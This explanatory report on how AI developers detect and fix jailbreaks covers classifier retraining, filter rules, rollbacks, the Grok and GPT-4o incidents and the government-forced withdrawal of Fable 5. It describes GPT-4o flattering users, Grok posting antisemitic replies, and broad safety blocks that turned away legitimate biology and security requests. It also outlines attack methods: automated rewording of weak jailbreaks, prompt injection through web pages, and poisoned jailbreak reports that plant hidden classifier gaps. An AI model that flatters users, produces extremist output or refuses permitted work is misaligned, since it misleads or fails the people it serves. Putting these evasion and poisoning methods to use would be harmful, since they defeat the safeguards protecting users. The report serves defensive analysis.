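Resilient Cyber explains that severity scores weren't enough because CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or can reach the affected system. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. EPSS instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and its third version could achieve the same reduction in risk with an eighth of the work. The newsletter's author helped found a rival scoring project for AI flaws, so he has some stake in how Anthropic's proposal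 is received, but CISA evidently shares his criticism of CVSS.

CISA's four criteria apply fairly easily to jailbreaks. A developer could ask whether the affected model is open to the public or only to vetted partners, whether its logs show misuse, whether attackers can run the jailbreak automatically, and how much the jailbreak lets them do. It can answer the first question within minutes and usually start on the second within hours. Neither requires the slow comparison with other companies' models. CISA's requirement to look for earlier break-ins is also worth copying, because a fix does nothing about people who have already used the jailbreak.

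Three days is a poor target for AI developers because it covers only installing a patch that somebody else has already made. React's developers took four days from the first report to publish their fix for React2Shell, so an agency that then used its full three days would have patched its systems a week after the report. The developer of a hosted model can skip most of the installation time because it controls the servers, but it still has to detect the problem, confirm it and build the fix.

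Security researchers set a different kind of deadline when they tell a vendor that they will publish a flaw after a set period, whether or not a patch is ready. The best known is Project Zero's old 90-day deadline. Ninety days would be far too long for a jailbreak that is already spreading. In the example where misuse doubles every 12 hours, successes pass 1,000 on the fourth day.

Publishing a jailbreak because a developer missed its deadline would also do much more harm than publishing a software flaw. Users who read about a software flaw can at least switch off the affected program or put a filter in front of it. Most of the people a jailbroken model could harm can't use the details to protect themselves, while attackers can copy the prompt and use it at once. A researcher could still pressure a slow developer by announcing the missed deadline without revealing how the jailbreak works.

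## Fixing a jailbreak without replacing the model

A developer that has to block a jailbreak within a day has no time to train a new model, so it uses a hotfix, a quick change to something around the existing model. The fastest hotfixes stop particular people or wordings, while slower ones can stop a whole type of jailbreak. Because the slower ones affect every user at once, a mistake does more harm and testing takes up a larger part of the response time.

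### Suspending accounts

Suspending an account doesn't change the model, so everyone else who has the jailbreak can keep using it. But a suspension needs no testing, so it can take effect as soon as someone decides on it, and a wrong decision usually harms only one customer. If that customer is a business with its own app, the app's users lose access too. OpenAI may also close the same user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of a company post.

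Account bans work best against attackers who are still searching for a jailbreak, and much less well against people who copy a finished one. AISI spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI switched off its account bans so that the testers could keep going. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by the end, the testers set off many warnings before they found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI concludes that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost the account first.

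### Changing the instructions

OpenAI's response to a faulty GPT-4o update shows how fast a developer can change a model's system instructions. The update went out on Friday 25 April 2025 and made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying it changed the instructions late on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, less than a day later.

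Nobody was trying to make those instructions fail, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak is, so adding one more line of instructions is probably a weak defence. A strongly worded line may also make the model refuse harmless requests on the same subject.

Showing a model examples of safe behaviour may work better than giving it instructions. Chen, Wei and colleagues found in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* that even a few examples of safe responses to a particular jailbreak made models much more resistant to it. Their system stores such examples and adds the relevant ones to the prompt for each request. A developer could add examples for a new jailbreak without any training, though the model then has to process more text for each request.

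### Adding a filter rule

A filter rule blocks any request that contains a certain pattern of text. A language model can write one from a single example of a jailbreak, and the developer can check it against a set of harmless requests before switching it on. Rules work well against people who paste a jailbreak from social media without altering it. They also block people with a good reason to quote the jailbreak, such as researchers asking how it works.

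An attacker can often get round a rule by rewording the prompt. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard classifier in use at the Chinese security company Sangfor. It points out that a jailbreak in a new form matches none of a developer's accumulated rules. Systems that compare new requests with stored attacks have a similar weakness, because they can't store an attack until it has been used against someone.

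### Moving the threshold

A safeguard classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold means changing one number, with no training, but it is practical only when the jailbroken requests score just below the current threshold. Suppose a classifier blocks everything above 0.5 and the jailbroken requests score about 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would block them, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.35 and 0.5. But if the jailbreak disguises a request so well that it scores 0.02, the developer would have to block nearly everything to catch it.

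This is one way to widen the safety margin, which Anthropic says it made larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Much of the burden falls on people who defend computer systems. The margin covers a large share of requests to scan public systems or to find flaws that other tools can already find, and it sometimes covers ordinary debugging.

A block that is broader than necessary can take weeks to narrow. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so people who asked about their lab results got an answer from a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining. The new version, released in August, cut these diversions by about 85%, though it still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and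 molecular design. Anthropic argues that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, which seems a fair defence of a broad block at launch. The case also suggests that a broad hotfix imposed in an afternoon may inconvenience legitimate users for much longer than the jailbreak would have lasted.

### When the fault is in ordinary software

Some reported bypasses depend mostly on security flaws in the product rather than on what the model or the classifier has learned. In July 2025, testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with an attack on the AI itself could take over the session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

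AISI's work that summer led to more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to repair the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and only some to train its classifiers further. In several configurations, for instance, harmful content could pass in or out without reaching the moderation system, so more classifier training would not have helped. It's therefore worth checking for a software fault before starting on a slower fix.

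### Learning a fix from one example

Retraining the classifier is the main way to block a whole type of jailbreak rather than a single prompt. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed making this the centre of a developer's defence. Attackers had publicly broken even strong new safeguards within hours of release, and a decade of similar work on image recognition had made little progress. The paper suggested that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and block each type after seeing a handful of examples.

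One example is far too little to train on. Peng and colleagues address this with a technique they call jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model summarises the strategy behind the observed jailbreak and then writes new prompts that apply the same strategy to other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts to generate such prompts for each strategy. They mixed the results with harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so that the classifier would also learn what to let through.

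To test the idea, the researchers built a benchmark around six published jailbreak strategies and three models, GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight ones. A classifier checked requests before they reached each model. The researchers gave each of five defences a few successful jailbreaks from each strategy to adapt to. They then measured how often new attacks of the same types succeeded, how often altered versions of them succeeded, and how many harmless requests the system refused.

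| Defence | What changes | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | The classifier's own weights | Success cut over 240-fold on known types and over 15-fold on altered versions, after one example of each |
| Filter rules | A language model writes text patterns to block | Success cut over 15-fold on known types after one example, but clearly worse on altered versions |
| Simple statistical classifier | It learns from numerical summaries of the prompts | Improved with more examples, but also clearly worse on altered versions |
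| Examples for the classifier | The five most similar known jailbreaks go into its instructions | Held up better than filter rules on altered versions |
| Added text | A language model writes a passage to attach to each user's request | Sometimes did better on altered versions than on known types |

All five methods increased the number of harmless requests refused, with the smallest increase for the retrained classifier. The test may slightly understate that increase, because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection.

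Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the observed jailbreaks alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across known types and altered versions. Adding the full set of variants cut that to about 1.3%. The variants helped filter rules less, where they only halved the attack success rate. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped the retrained classifier, but not as much as writing more of them.

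The benchmark doesn't include an attacker who studies the new classifier and tries again. Peng and colleagues wrote the altered versions beforehand, and they acknowledge that people who know how the method works might design jailbreaks to evade it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from the model's answer, which won't always be true.

### Why a reworded jailbreak can still work

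A classifier learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If every harmful example has the same odd opening sentence, the classifier may learn to block that sentence, and an attacker could get past it by leaving the sentence out. Varied examples make this less likely because the jailbreak strategy becomes the only thing they share. But the generated variants resemble the jailbreak they came from, so the classifier gets less training on versions that differ in other ways.

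The gap between 240-fold and 15-fold could affect whether a developer catches an attacker. Suppose a jailbreak worked on half of all attempts before the fix. A 240-fold cut lowers the success rate to 0.2%, so an attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. For an altered version, a 15-fold cut leaves a 3.3% success rate, and 21 attempts would be enough. A developer may well notice and ban someone who makes 330 attempts, but 21 could easily pass as ordinary use.

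Attackers can also automate the rewording. Anthropic reports that government testers from CAISI and AISI built a system that kept adjusting a weak jailbreak until it became universal. A developer that blocks a weak jailbreak should therefore expect attackers to try variants of it.

Retraining sometimes carries over to prompts the developer has never seen. Sangfor's classifier had F1 scores between 92 and 97 out of 100 on published versions of three jailbreak types, after training only on examples of those types that Sangfor had generated. (F1 falls when a classifier misses attacks or blocks harmless requests.) But Willison considers 99% a failing grade in security, because a determined attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He does see an advantage in OpenAI's ability to watch all of its users for new attacks, which lets it protect most people after the first few incidents, though not the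 first victims.

### How long retraining takes in practice

Anthropic adopted the method for its own safeguards. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier classifier. Staff split the prompts by date, generated variants from the older half, retrained the classifier on them, and tested it on the newer half. Retraining cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the benchmark because real people had varied their attacks as they went. But they were responding to the old classifier, so the test doesn't show how long they would have needed to get past the new one.

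Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it took another one to two hours, and deploying it could add days. Anthropic therefore planned on 1 to 10 days to adjust a classifier, and weeks to months for attacks that need a new kind of defence. Faster training would hardly shorten the response, since training is already the shortest step.

Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could mean 36 to 73 days a year. It considered this tolerable for biological and chemical weapons because it assumed an attacker would need help over weeks or months and would keep losing access. Taking 1 to 10 days to fix a jailbreak is too slow for cyberattacks, since an attacker as fast as the one behind the PaperCut campaign would finish before the fix arrived.

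Sangfor has published a more detailed timetable. Since April 2026, AI agents have done most of the work of updating its classifier.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the new threat and collect at least 30 examples | About 2 hours |
| Agents write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples | About 5 hours |
| Agents check the examples and select from them | About 3 hours |
| Training | About 6 hours |
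| Extra corrective training, if the result falls short | About 8 hours |

A round therefore takes 16 to 24 hours. Staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same job and could manage three or four new threats a month. Between April and June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was a jailbreak in a language for which the agents wrote poor examples, and they handed it to the staff after two failed rounds. These times are counted from when the company notices a problem, and Ming and colleagues say that release review still limits the pace, so the full response time must be longer. The system works only on single requests and single exchanges, not long conversations.

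Learning systems differ in how they detect gaps in their defenses. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that retrains itself when requests look unusual. When Ming and colleagues compared it with their own system, it never reacted to two new kinds of harmful content, because the requests were in ordinary language. Sangfor learned of such gaps mainly from its customers. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that, without human involvement, searches for newly published jailbreak research and datasets and adds them to its knowledge base.

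Most published classifiers remain fixed after deployment. *DARWIN* (2026) names six well-known families that do, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. A business that relies on one of these and has no staff to retrain it may be limited to the faster fixes.

### Training the model itself

The slowest option is to train the model further so that it declines the request by itself. OpenAI does something similar for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent, to defend against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for new methods. When it finds one that works, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it. The company has released at least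 one model trained this way to all Atlas users.

OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop but doesn't say how long it takes. Its advantage is that OpenAI's own attacker may find an attack, and so start the loop, before outsiders do. The company also uses the attacks to improve its monitoring and instructions, which it can presumably change faster than the model.

Further training produces new weights, so strictly speaking it replaces the model with a slightly different one. The change can affect any of the model's behaviour, as OpenAI learned when an update made GPT-4o flatter people, so it needs the broadest testing. Unlike the protection from a separate filter or classifier, the new resistance stays with the model wherever it runs. OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to disappear.

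### What a rushed fix costs

A new classifier that looks almost perfect in testing can still be a nuisance in use. Suppose a service receives 10 million legitimate requests a day, and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If another 1,000 requests a day use the jailbreak and the classifier catches 99% of those, it blocks 990 attacks, so there are about ten wrong blocks for each right one. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that its users might see more wrong blocks as it refined its classifiers against new threats. Wrong blocks did increase with the June classifier for Fable 5.

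A small test can't detect a change of this size. If the old classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of requests and the new one 0.6%, a test on 1,000 harmless requests should produce about 5 and 6 wrong blocks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 requests, the test should produce about 500 and 600, which is a clear difference. Nobody can collect and check 100,000 harmless requests in the middle of an incident, so the developer needs to have them ready. Alternatively, it could let the new classifier score live traffic for an hour without blocking anything. That would cover more than 400,000 requests, and staff would only have to review a sample of those where the two classifiers disagreed.

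The average can also hide a problem for one group of users. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the retrained classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Few people ask such questions, so the overall rate would hardly change, but biologists would notice the extra blocks. Anthropic thought training on more harmless biology would probably correct this.

Sangfor's original classifier blocked 67% of the harmless requests written in one new jailbreak style. After training on harmful and harmless examples in that style, it wrongly blocked 1.7% and still caught about 98% of the attacks. The harmless examples take time to write and check, but without them the classifier would learn to block any request in that style.

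Misuse continues while the developer tests a fix. In the earlier example where misuse doubles every 12 hours, a fix at hour 24 allows about 32 successes. Another day of testing raises the total to about 179, which is 147 more. Suppose that releasing the fix untested would wrongly block another 0.5% of requests that day, or 50,000. The developer should then release at once if one successful misuse does more harm than about 340 wrong blocks. That is almost certainly true for a jailbreak that produces working exploits, but not for one that produces rude jokes. The choice is easier if the developer can restore the old classifier within minutes, because it can then release the fix first and keep testing.

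### When the reports themselves are an attack

A developer that trains on reported jailbreaks to fix them lets strangers contribute to its training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can abuse this. The researchers ran the Rapid Response method with a recent version of Llama Guard as the classifier and Google's Gemini models writing variants of the reported jailbreaks, and corrupted about 1% of the training examples. This took only 18 corrupted reports for a training set of 6,000, because the method turns each report into several training examples.

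Corrupted reports can make the classifier block harmless requests of a kind the attacker chooses, such as questions on one subject or mentions of one company. For some kinds, it blocked every request. Corrupted reports can also leave a hidden gap, known only to the attacker, that let through up to 96% of harmful requests. The classifier still caught the jailbreaks it had trained on, so a developer who checked only whether the fix worked would have missed both problems. Users would complain about the false blocks, but a hidden gap might go unnoticed until somebody used it.

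Huang and colleagues tested two remedies. The first used another AI model to screen each report before the system generated variants from it. The screening model missed about 10% of the corrupted reports and wrongly rejected about 4% of the clean ones. An attacker who needs 18 corrupted reports to get through would therefore have to submit about 180, which a developer ought to notice. The second remedy used a model trained to resist this kind of manipulation to generate the variants. In the one case they tried, wrong blocks on the targeted subject fell from 98% to zero. However, the attack used fixed wording, and Huang and colleagues expect attackers who adapt to these defences to do better. Before publishing, they warned the developers they thought the problem might affect.

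The danger of poisoning is probably greatest for systems that update themselves without supervision. *GuardrailAgent* chooses new datasets partly by their popularity, which an attacker might be able to fake. At Sangfor, staff confirm every new threat before the agents start work, a step Ming and colleagues keep to make the system hard to poison. Confirmation alone may not be enough, because the corrupted reports in Huang and colleagues' experiments were also working jailbreaks and would pass a simple check. But Sangfor's agents also check that each generated example has the right label, which should catch many of the corrupted ones. The two checks take up to 5 of the 16 hours in a normal round, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip them.

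## Rolling back or withdrawing a deployed model

When no hotfix is good enough or will be ready in time, the developer can return users to an earlier version of the model (a rollback) or take the model out of use (a withdrawal). Either can end the exposure much sooner than retraining. But a rollback helps only if the earlier version is safer, and a withdrawal takes the model away from people who were using it properly. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, many security experts thought the shutdown did more harm than the jailbreak that prompted it.

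### What a rollback needs

To roll back a model, the developer needs an earlier version it can run immediately. Storing old weights is cheap, but a popular model runs on many machines, and each one has to load the old weights before it can serve users. If they all did this at once, the service would go down, so the developer has to switch them in batches or keep spare machines ready. It may also have to restore the old system instructions and classifiers, because the current ones were made for the newer model.

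A rollback also needs routing, meaning control over which version answers which user. Large developers mostly have this already. OpenAI tests updates on a small number of users before a full release, which requires running two versions side by side. Anthropic can switch models for a single request. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Cloud partners have to make the same change, or their customers will keep using the faulty version.

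Someone has to decide to roll back or withdraw a model before any of this can start, and that person has to be available at awkward times. OpenAI recognised the problem with its GPT-4o update on a Sunday, and the US government's demand reached Anthropic on a Friday. A developer whose chief executive must approve every rollback needs a deputy with the same authority, or it will lose hours finding someone to approve one.

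### When the older version doesn't help

A rollback does not help if the older version has the same flaw, as with the jailbreak that worked on both DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4-Pro. The developer can check by trying the jailbreak on the old version first, which should take minutes.

The older version may also be easier to break, as Opus 4.8 was for Anthropic's automated attacker. Moving all users from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would therefore give attackers a less capable model with weaker protection. That is an improvement only if the danger comes from the newer model's extra abilities.

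A rollback can also break products that customers have built on the new model. Customers write their instructions for that model and may come to rely on it for tasks the old one can't finish, so an overnight switch may cause failures they have never tested for. The risk grows with time, so a rollback in the first week does much less damage than one a year later. Customers can protect themselves by regularly testing their products on a second model, but this costs money and helps only in an emergency.

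A rollback also undoes the update's improvements. When OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update that had made the model more flattering, users lost changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and give it fresher data.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing that update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they made their quick change to the system instructions, and on Monday they began the rollback. It took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributes to keeping the service stable and avoiding new problems. Everyone was back on the old version around Tuesday 29 April, about four days after the release finished.

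Detection took roughly half of those four days, and the decision and the rollout took up to a day each. The rollout only restored a model that OpenAI already had, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI could have caught the problem before release. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery, the results of its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update early liked it, so it went ahead. Those users were unlikely to report the problem, because people tend to like a model that flatters them. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Blocking a launch would save far more time than a faster rollback, which could have shortened this episode by a day at most.

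### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that users of the social network X can bring into public conversations. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, a change to the software around Grok added outdated instructions to its usual ones. According to xAI, these led it to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, some of it unprompted.

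xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and started to investigate. At 3:13 p.m. they switched Grok off on X, a little over 16 hours after the change. They removed the outdated instructions and tested the repair on simulated versions of the posts that had set Grok off.

| | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty change goes live | 24 to 25 April | 7 July, about 11 p.m. |
| Staff recognise the problem | Sunday 27 April | Morning of 8 July |
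| First action | New instructions, late on Sunday | Switched off at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July |
| Detection time | About 2 days | Roughly 7 to 13 hours |
| Decision time | Hours for the instructions, up to a day for the rollback | Roughly 3 to 9 hours |
| Rollout time | About 24 hours for the rollback | Not published |

The ranges for Grok assume that "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon. xAI did not publish how long the shutdown itself took or when it finished the repair.

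The fault was in the software around the Grok model, so restoring an older model would not have helped. Undoing the previous night's change would have fixed it, but staff first had to find out which change was responsible, which they did by removing instructions and watching what happened. A developer that keeps one dated list of every change, including changes to instructions and ordinary code, can start by undoing the latest one.

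By xAI's account, staff investigated for hours while Grok kept posting. Switching it off in the morning and then looking for the cause would have cut the exposure by several hours. This would have caused fairly little disruption, since the shutdown affected only Grok's replies on X, not xAI's other services. Shutting a model down before finding the cause is much harder to justify when customers run their businesses on it.

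### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme early that month.

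Relations with the government were already strained. A couple of weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign telecommunications company with alleged links to China had access to Mythos. Anthropic cut off the company, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, it did so without any threat. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. An official complained that Anthropic knew somebody might jailbreak the model and released it anyway. But Anthropic had disclosed that risk at launch, so if the government did approve the release, it should have known about the risk too.

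Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else. The officials suggested that he tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also said that the cyber abilities of all the leading models worried him, not just Anthropic's.

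It's less clear why Amazon was testing the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

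### The hours before the order

The two sides agree that officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June and wanted it to act that day. They disagree about when the talks began, how much officials explained and whether the company refused to do anything.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details.

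| Time on 12 June (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic, according to an official |
| 1 p.m. | A government call sets a 90-minute deadline, according to the Anthropic source |
| 2:30 p.m. | That deadline would have passed |
| 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order reaches Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

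David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave the government's account the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Sacks also said Amodei didn't consider the jailbreak a serious risk. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was reachable. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat, but a source close to the company said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

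Nearly all of this comes from unnamed people with an interest in how the story is told. A week later, President Trump said of Amodei, "He responded to us very quickly" (Bloomberg, *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with his officials' complaints.

Still, parts of the two accounts can both be true. The government may have given no details in its first call, but Amazon had already told Anthropic about a jailbreak. Anthropic's executives also argued to officials that day that the technique was simple and worked on other models, so they must have figured out which jailbreak the government meant. And Anthropic could have been willing to discuss a fix but not to take the model down in the meantime, which officials might well have described as a refusal.

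Ninety minutes was not enough time for a fix, since Anthropic estimates that even a quick classifier update takes about a day. If officials offered a choice between fixing the jailbreak and withdrawing the model, as Sacks said, Anthropic could have done only the second by that deadline. The deadline wasn't strict, since the order arrived almost three hours after it would have passed.

### Why everyone lost access

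The order came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to have a government licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut every user out of both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it left its other models running.

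The shutdown took less than five hours from the arrival of the order, including any time the company spent working out what the order required. A developer can evidently withdraw a model from a very large number of users in an evening. Detection had taken two days at most, but it was done by Amazon rather than the developer.

The government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the news site teiss. Anthropic complied, though Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because its legal basis was never meant for models that people use over the internet.

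The jailbreak alone does not seem to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and relied on limiting who could use it. A source told Albergotti that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos, which might explain the order's scope, though he could not establish which group or how. Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

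### From withdrawal to return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, and they cite press reports that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer can meet that condition with current methods, so a model held to it would never be redeployed. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on a more realistic goal, a shared way to judge when a jailbreak is dangerous. This became the severity scale that Anthropic published in draft.

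Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter dated 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give the model to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

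Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but was released first because the government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. This suggests that a developer can shorten a withdrawal by restoring access to customers it has already vetted while everyone else waits for the fix. This works only if the vetting is done beforehand, because nobody can check thousands of organisations in the middle of an incident.

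The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Some Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point.

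The full response therefore took about three weeks, and customers had no access to Fable 5 for about 18 days of it. Anthropic hasn't published how that time was split between building the new classifier and negotiating. Even if the classifier took 10 days, the top of the company's usual estimate, the talks and government checks probably added at least a week.

### What the new classifier changed

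Anthropic worked with the government on the classifier that now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company did not publish how many more harmless coding requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies blocking them.

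Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. All eight models Anthropic listed, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce Fable 5's exploit code. Anthropic concludes that the jailbreak gave access to routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked only as a precaution.

These results make the fix look rather strange. When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. Blocking this particular jailbreak therefore takes little away from an attacker. The classifier could still be useful if it stops people from developing the technique to draw on Fable 5's stronger abilities. But Anthropic doesn't claim that anyone had done this, and it seems likely that the classifier's main purpose was to get the model back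 online.

Anthropic's first description of the problem, on 12 June, was incomplete. It said that the technique had found a few minor, known flaws in a demonstration, but did not mention the exploit code. The code turned out to be easy to reproduce on other models, so the omission didn't change the conclusion. But the omission shows why a government might hesitate to rely on a developer's same-day assessment of its own product.

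### The case for acting at once

The company that warned officials was a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud partners, so it had little reason to exaggerate. Officials believed that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too. One official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. On that view, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could expose abilities that no other public model had, and further discussion would give attackers more time to find the same technique.

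This reasoning is sound up to a point, since a temporary block is the safer mistake while the severity is unknown. Anthropic's main objection was that pulling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is a good argument against withdrawing a model for weeks, but a weaker one against pausing it for a day or two to investigate. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". If Anthropic had paused the model itself, it might have faced only a short interruption that it controlled, though nobody can know whether that would have satisfied officials.

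The government's case depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, but the published descriptions of Amazon's report don't support this. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said that Fable 5 could demonstrate flaws, but that only the Mythos models could turn them into fully automated attacks. Anthropic says that testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

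The case for acting at once also gets weaker each day. On the first evening, officials had Amazon's warning and Anthropic's insistence that its product was fine. Within three days, outside experts were making the same argument as Anthropic, and anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could have tested that argument. Unless the government had other evidence, such as proof of the suspected Chinese access, it's hard to see why Fable 5 had to stay offline for another two weeks.

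### The case that the shutdown hurt defenders

The most informed critic was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic had sent her Amazon's report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The output that worried officials was a set of scripts for checking whether a patch works.

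A script that checks a patch often has to try to exploit the flaw, so the same few lines of code can serve a defender or an attacker. Moussouris concludes that a developer can't remove a model's ability to write such scripts without making it worse at repairing software. She also expects foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls can't reach, to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

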